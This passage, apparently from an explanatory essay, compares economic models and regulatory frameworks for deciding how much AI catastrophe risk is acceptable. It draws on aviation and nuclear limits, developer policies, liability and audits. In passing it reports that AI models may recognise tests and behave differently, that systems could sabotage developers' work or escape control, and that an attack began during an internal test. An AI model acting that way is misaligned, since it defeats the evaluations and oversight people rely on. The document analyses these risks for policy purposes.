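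Even with these budgets, much of the risk remains. In the baseline, two thirds of it is left, partly because half cannot be removed. Eliminating 95 percent of the removable part would cost about 43 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

However, the budgets in the March 2025 version of the paper appear too large on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and remove a third of a 1 percent risk, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The error seems to come from mismatched units. Jones measures income over ten years but the value of a life in single years of consumption, so lives count ten times too heavily. With matching units, the first dollar spent in the baseline prevents about 40 cents of harm, so the best budget is zero. By a rough recalculation, only about 15 percent of the simulations would justify any spending.

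Jones's conclusion can still hold if the danger is larger or safety work is more effective. With the units corrected, an initial risk of 10 percent would again justify spending 15.8 percent of GDP, and a risk of 5 percent would justify 8.3 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also conclude in *The Economics of p(doom)* that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies substantial investment in AI safety.

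### A programme for one government

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley evaluate a specific list of measures for the United States. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the risk at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. That gives each American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

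Shulman and Thornley's measures include vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, nuclear agreements and AI safety research, and would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the whole list would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At a cautious $7 million a life, and discounting the benefit by 7 percent a year for ten years, saving those lives is worth $646 billion, or $517 billion counting only Americans alive today. With assumptions they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

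The argument's weak point is the estimated risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and suggesting that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious figures, the programme would cost more than it saved if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

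At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI. That part would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. In Jones's baseline, $10 billion of spending would reduce that chance by only about 1 in 800,000. The two papers use similar values for lives, so their disagreement about whether modest spending is worthwhile comes mostly from different assumptions about how much each dollar reduces the risk.

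### When standing still is also dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticize models that treat a halt in technology as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress can reduce the total risk by bringing protective inventions sooner. It can also make people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. In the 2024 version, they call the resulting rise and later fall in danger an "existential risk Kuznets curve". They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. When growth is below that rate, speeding it up can increase both consumption and safety.

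Suppose a society faces a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe each year until it develops good defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 39 percent. If the society progresses twice as fast and the yearly risk stays the same, the total falls to 22 percent. But if the danger comes from the inventions themselves, and each of ten inventions carries a 5 percent risk, the total is 40 percent at any speed. Rushing might also make each invention more dangerous.

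Advanced AI could involve both kinds of danger, so we can't tell from the argument alone whether to develop it faster. Wealth also may not make countries more careful. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that fear of a rival can push a country to build dangerous technology however rich it is.

### Deaths during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might learn to prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares the risk of developing such a system with the deaths that would continue without it. He counts only people alive now.

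Bostrom assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When the only choices are to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that everyone dies. This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

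People can also wait for the technology to become safer. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe now and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. The best delay is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The following delays are calculated from it.

| Risk now | Safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
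|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile if safety progress is very slow, and fast progress soon makes the risk acceptable. In the middle column, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Waiting another year would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but would reduce each person's chance of benefiting from the launch by about as much. If safety work removes half the risk each year, they should wait until the risk is about 3 percent.

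Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished AI system. He therefore favours developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. In his basic model, discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the best delay. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or become permanent.

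Like Jones, Bostrom attributes longer lives to AI. He accepts that if other treatments were about to slow ageing by 90 percent, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, although they could change his advice more than many of the factors he does examine.

### The models compared

| Model | Who counts | What a catastrophe destroys | What caution costs | Risk accepted |
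|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Present and future people, with later years discounted | All human life | Faster growth and perhaps longer lives | 0–33% in the first version, 2–95% in the second |
| Houlden | Present and future people, with later years discounted | All human life | Growth postponed by a pause | About 14% in the example without a pause |
| Jones on spending | People alive now | Their remaining years | Consumption given up for safety work | 0.67% in the baseline; the full 1% with corrected units |
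| Shulman and Thornley | Americans | At least 5 billion lives | $400 billion over ten years | About 1.75% over the decade, after a cut of 0.1 points |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity over time | Civilization | Longer exposure to existing dangers | No single figure; the lowest total risk usually requires some growth |
| Bostrom | People alive now | Their remaining years and the chance of longer lives | Deaths from age and disease during the delay | Up to 97% if the alternative is never; 3% or 19% in two examples with waiting |

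### Nobody knows the probabilities

In Jones's growth model, raising the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent lowers the total risk worth accepting from 33 percent to zero. Estimates of the actual risk differ by far more. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, while Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give a meaningful probability. Surveys don't resolve this disagreement. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted machine learning researchers' answers by an implausible amount.

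The effectiveness of safety work is equally uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that wants to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. The model's inputs, based on the judgements of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, imply a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. The company could reduce this to 8 percent by first putting all its computing power into safety research, but its customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services.

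But if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could stay within both limits. Gan doesn't measure lost services and lost lives in the same units, so the model can't show whether 8 percent is low enough.

### What future generations are worth

Bostrom's 97 percent depends on counting only people who already exist. If humanity's survival would also bring 100,000 years of future people's lives for each person alive today, with or without superintelligence, his simple calculation would accept a risk of only about 1.3 percent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. In another exchange about the paper, one reply to critics was that governments usually count even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners.

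Counting future people does not always lower the acceptable risk. Jones describes a world where the same number of people are born every year. If AI doubled their lifespans, twice as many people would be alive at any time. Someone who wanted to maximize total human well-being, and valued future years as much as the present, would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction in exchange. If AI instead brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, the acceptable risk approaches zero as the weight given to the future increases.

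Shulman and Thornley think governments should not base their policy on the value of future generations. A government that treated the loss of those generations as overwhelmingly bad might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would achieve almost as much safety, and that a democracy could adopt it.

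### Prices from small risks

The value of a statistical life is estimated from people's choices about small risks of death, often around 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley's programme would change each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800, which is not very far from that range. Jones applies the same rate to a risk of 1 in 100. At that rate, people would pay $5 million to avoid a 1 in 2 risk, which is more than most people earn in a lifetime. The rate therefore probably overstates what people would pay to avoid very large risks.

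Jones's model could also understate how bad extinction would be. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk either way. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse and so would accept less risk. When a disaster leaves survivors, they can raise the orphans and rebuild. Someone who dies in an extinction also loses everyone and everything that would have outlived them.

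### Who agreed to the risk?

A worker who takes a dangerous job for higher pay has usually agreed to the danger, but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe, and nobody could compensate the victims if everyone died. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. A patient can refuse surgery, but the launch would endanger everyone, including people who had refused to take the risk.

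The acceptable risk also varies from person to person. If AI would add 20 years to everyone's life, Bostrom calculates that a person with 8 years left should accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 71 percent, and a person with 60 years left only up to 25 percent. He expects people who are old, sick or poor to benefit from an earlier launch, and suggests that giving priority to the worst off would favour launching sooner. But these people may not want an earlier launch. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström says that he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, and that he finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent".

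Requiring everyone's consent would not settle the question, because delay also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. A patient whom AI could have saved might reasonably object to waiting. But the lack of consent is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the few companies that build AI systems.

Those companies have reasons to accept more risk than society should. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to deploy advanced AI. A planner acting for both would count the harm to each, and so would require a larger benefit before deploying it than either rival would. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that it would be rational for selfish decision-makers to accept even more. He worries that they might respond to better safety techniques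 by taking bigger gambles, which could cancel some of the gain in safety. Jones thinks the companies' choices are almost certainly inefficient for society, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

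## How do developers and governments now decide what AI risk is acceptable?

AI companies already release models that they believe carry a small risk of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can never reduce risks to zero but can make them very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Other dangerous industries have also had to decide how small a risk must be to be acceptable, and some of them use a number.

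### Limits for aircraft and reactors

In aviation, each possible failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a chance of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and faulty aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more system-caused accidents than this. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

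The limit leaves some risk. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, a fleet that just met the limit would have about five such accidents a year. Regulators based the limit on what the industry had already achieved, and did not calculate the point at which the next safety measure would cost more than it saved.

The British nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when part of an underground road collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

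Suppose a safety system would prevent one death, on average, over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values a life at £2 million. By the shop owner's rule, the operator should buy the system only if it costs less than £2 million. British regulators have suggested tilting this cost-benefit test towards safety by multiplying the benefit by between 2 and 10 when the public is at risk, so this operator might have to pay up to £20 million.

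### Why engineers can check these numbers

Nobody could confirm the aviation limit by test flights alone. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a design met it would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, equivalent to one aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead test the components and combine the results. If an aircraft has three independent hydraulic systems, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance of losing all three in that hour is one in a billion.

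Such calculations can be badly wrong. In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and the debris cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems. The crash killed 112 people. But investigators recovered the engine parts and found the crack that had caused the failure. The regulator then required changes to other aircraft of the same type.

AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophic failures, and they don't assemble a model from parts with known failure rates. Unlike a hydraulic pump, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

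Aviation and nuclear regulators can also demand evidence and withhold a licence. In the United States, AI companies have provided most of what the public knows about their models' risks, and the government has encouraged them to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

### What the AI rules require

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. It is easier to test whether a model can help a novice make a weapon than to estimate the chance that somebody will use the model to kill a million people.

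| Rules | Acceptable probability | Capability thresholds | Who judges the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | None set; developers may add risk estimates | Yes, written by the developer | The developer, subject to EU enforcement |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | None | Yes | The chief executive and a safety officer |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | None | Yes | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

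The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. In its fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers agree to set criteria for accepting systemic risks, such as a loss of control, and to use them to decide whether to proceed with a model. For the most important risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached. Developers must also leave a safety margin and justify their choices. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act since August 2, 2026, and can request information or recall a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

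Anthropic sets a cost-benefit standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), where it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs to the world. For dangerous capabilities, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety. For example, if a system could sabotage its developer's work, the developer should argue strongly that the system will not irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

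Much therefore depends on what people mean by words such as "strong". In its August report, Anthropic says that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it existed. If those phrases meant 1 percent and 70 percent, the chance that such misalignment existed and the safeguards failed would be 0.3 percent. At 5 percent and 55 percent, it would be about 2.3 percent.

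People can disagree about capability thresholds too. One of Anthropic's thresholds is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold to meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research institute METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on November 10, five days after that review, Anthropic announced in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and had concluded a day earlier that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

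OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In the April 2025 version, a model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which again leaves the acceptable level to judgement.

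### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988.

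A safety case makes the developer set out its assumptions so that other people can challenge them, but somebody still has to choose an acceptable level of risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), for example, uses "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, which depends on that choice.

A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found the document full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. An AI developer with a long record of harmless models could make the same mistake.

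### Could regulators set a number for AI?

MIT physicist Max Tegmark and his students proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate the probability that a very powerful system would escape human control. They compared this to the calculation physicists made before the first nuclear test of whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

The right limit isn't obvious. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would equal the yearly chance of the catastrophe, so the British nuclear limit would make any chance above 1 in 10,000 a year unacceptable. Shulman and Thornley's estimates put each American's combined yearly risk of dying from AI, pandemics or nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000, ten times that limit.

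But the nuclear regulator is stricter about accidents that would kill 100 or more people, which it limits to 1 in 100,000 a year. If the limit kept falling in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed 8 billion people would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, far below the risk from asteroids. The regulator never intended this figure or the earlier one to apply to human extinction, and the two differ by a factor of 800 million.

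A numerical limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, and outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong. As a compromise, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that developers use an acceptable level of risk to help set capability thresholds, then base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. Suppose the acceptable chance of a mass-casualty attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and experts think a model with a certain ability would create a 1 in 1,000 chance if it had no safeguards. The safeguards would then have to stop at least nine attacks in ten. The experts may be wrong, but testers can measure how often the safeguards fail.

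### Why developers accept more risk than society would

Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in assets, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $10 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so even if courts held it fully liable, its expected payment would be $1 billion. A $2 billion safety programme that halved the chance of harm would prevent $5 billion of expected loss but save the company only $500 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not buy it.

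Steven Shavell analysed this situation in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem, which adds to the usual problem of externalities. A developer also receives only part of the benefits of its models, which could in principle make it too cautious, but competition pushes it to be less cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

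Both companies' frameworks allow for pressure from competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes how the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The current policy commits it to delaying a highly capable model only while Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says it may still pause in other circumstances. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

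Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline such as the models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use inconsistent baselines. If five companies offer equally dangerous models, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own would change little, even when the total risk is far too high. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust when the marginal-risk argument plays a major role in its decision.

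### Liability and insurance

Liability works best when the company can afford to pay. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is smaller if courts hold a company liable only when it was careless, because taking proper care then removes its whole liability. Under that rule, the company in the example would buy the $2 billion safety programme if it had at least $200 billion in assets. If it had to pay for all harm however careful it was, it would need at least $400 billion.

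If the failure killed everyone, no court could make the company pay. Its managers would also die, which gives them some reason to be careful, but that reason reflects how much they value their own lives rather than the lives of 8 billion other people.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil suggested that courts could get around this by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that reveal a danger of much larger ones. If 100 repairable accidents typically happened for every $10 trillion catastrophe, each accident would carry an extra $100 billion in damages. A company would have a reason to prevent both the accidents and the catastrophe. However, nobody knows the actual ratio, and one such award would bankrupt the company in the example.

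Compulsory insurance could make a company take account of losses larger than its assets. If the company had to insure the full $1 trillion at a premium equal to the expected loss, the safety programme would cut its premium from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the company would buy the programme. This requires an insurer that can judge how well the programme works and pay $1 trillion. Insurance arrangements for American nuclear plants provide only about $16 billion for an accident, and federal law limits the operators' liability to about that sum. An insurer would also have no financial reason to charge for the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

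### Audits and prior approval

Audits and prior approval can still work when a failure is unrecoverable, because they happen before it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 62 to 87 percent of experts, depending on the type of risk, agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce that risk. The survey measured expert opinion and did not test how well audits work.

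METR's recent work at Anthropic shows some of the difficulties of outside evaluation. Scripps News reports that METR doesn't accept payment for such work but gets access to models from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder for others to check but argued that the details could show competitors how to speed up. METR could criticize Anthropic's reasoning but could not block a release, and it published its review of the July models only four days before Anthropic released newer ones.

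In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models before training them or using them internally. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A rule that applied only to public releases could have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test.

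Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts.

Under prior approval, the result may depend mostly on who has the burden of proof. If credible estimates of a model's risk range from 0.01 percent to 10 percent, a government that must prove the model dangerous will probably have to allow it, whereas a developer that must prove it safe will probably fail. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that an earlier draft bill from the company would have made it extremely hard for the US government to block a model, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

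Some legislators instead want a corner solution, with no superintelligent AI at all. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes stopping development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Foreign development also limits what prior approval can achieve, since an American regulator can't block a model trained in China. Amodei estimates that American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right, a much longer delay would reduce the total risk only if China also slowed down or its developers were equally careful.
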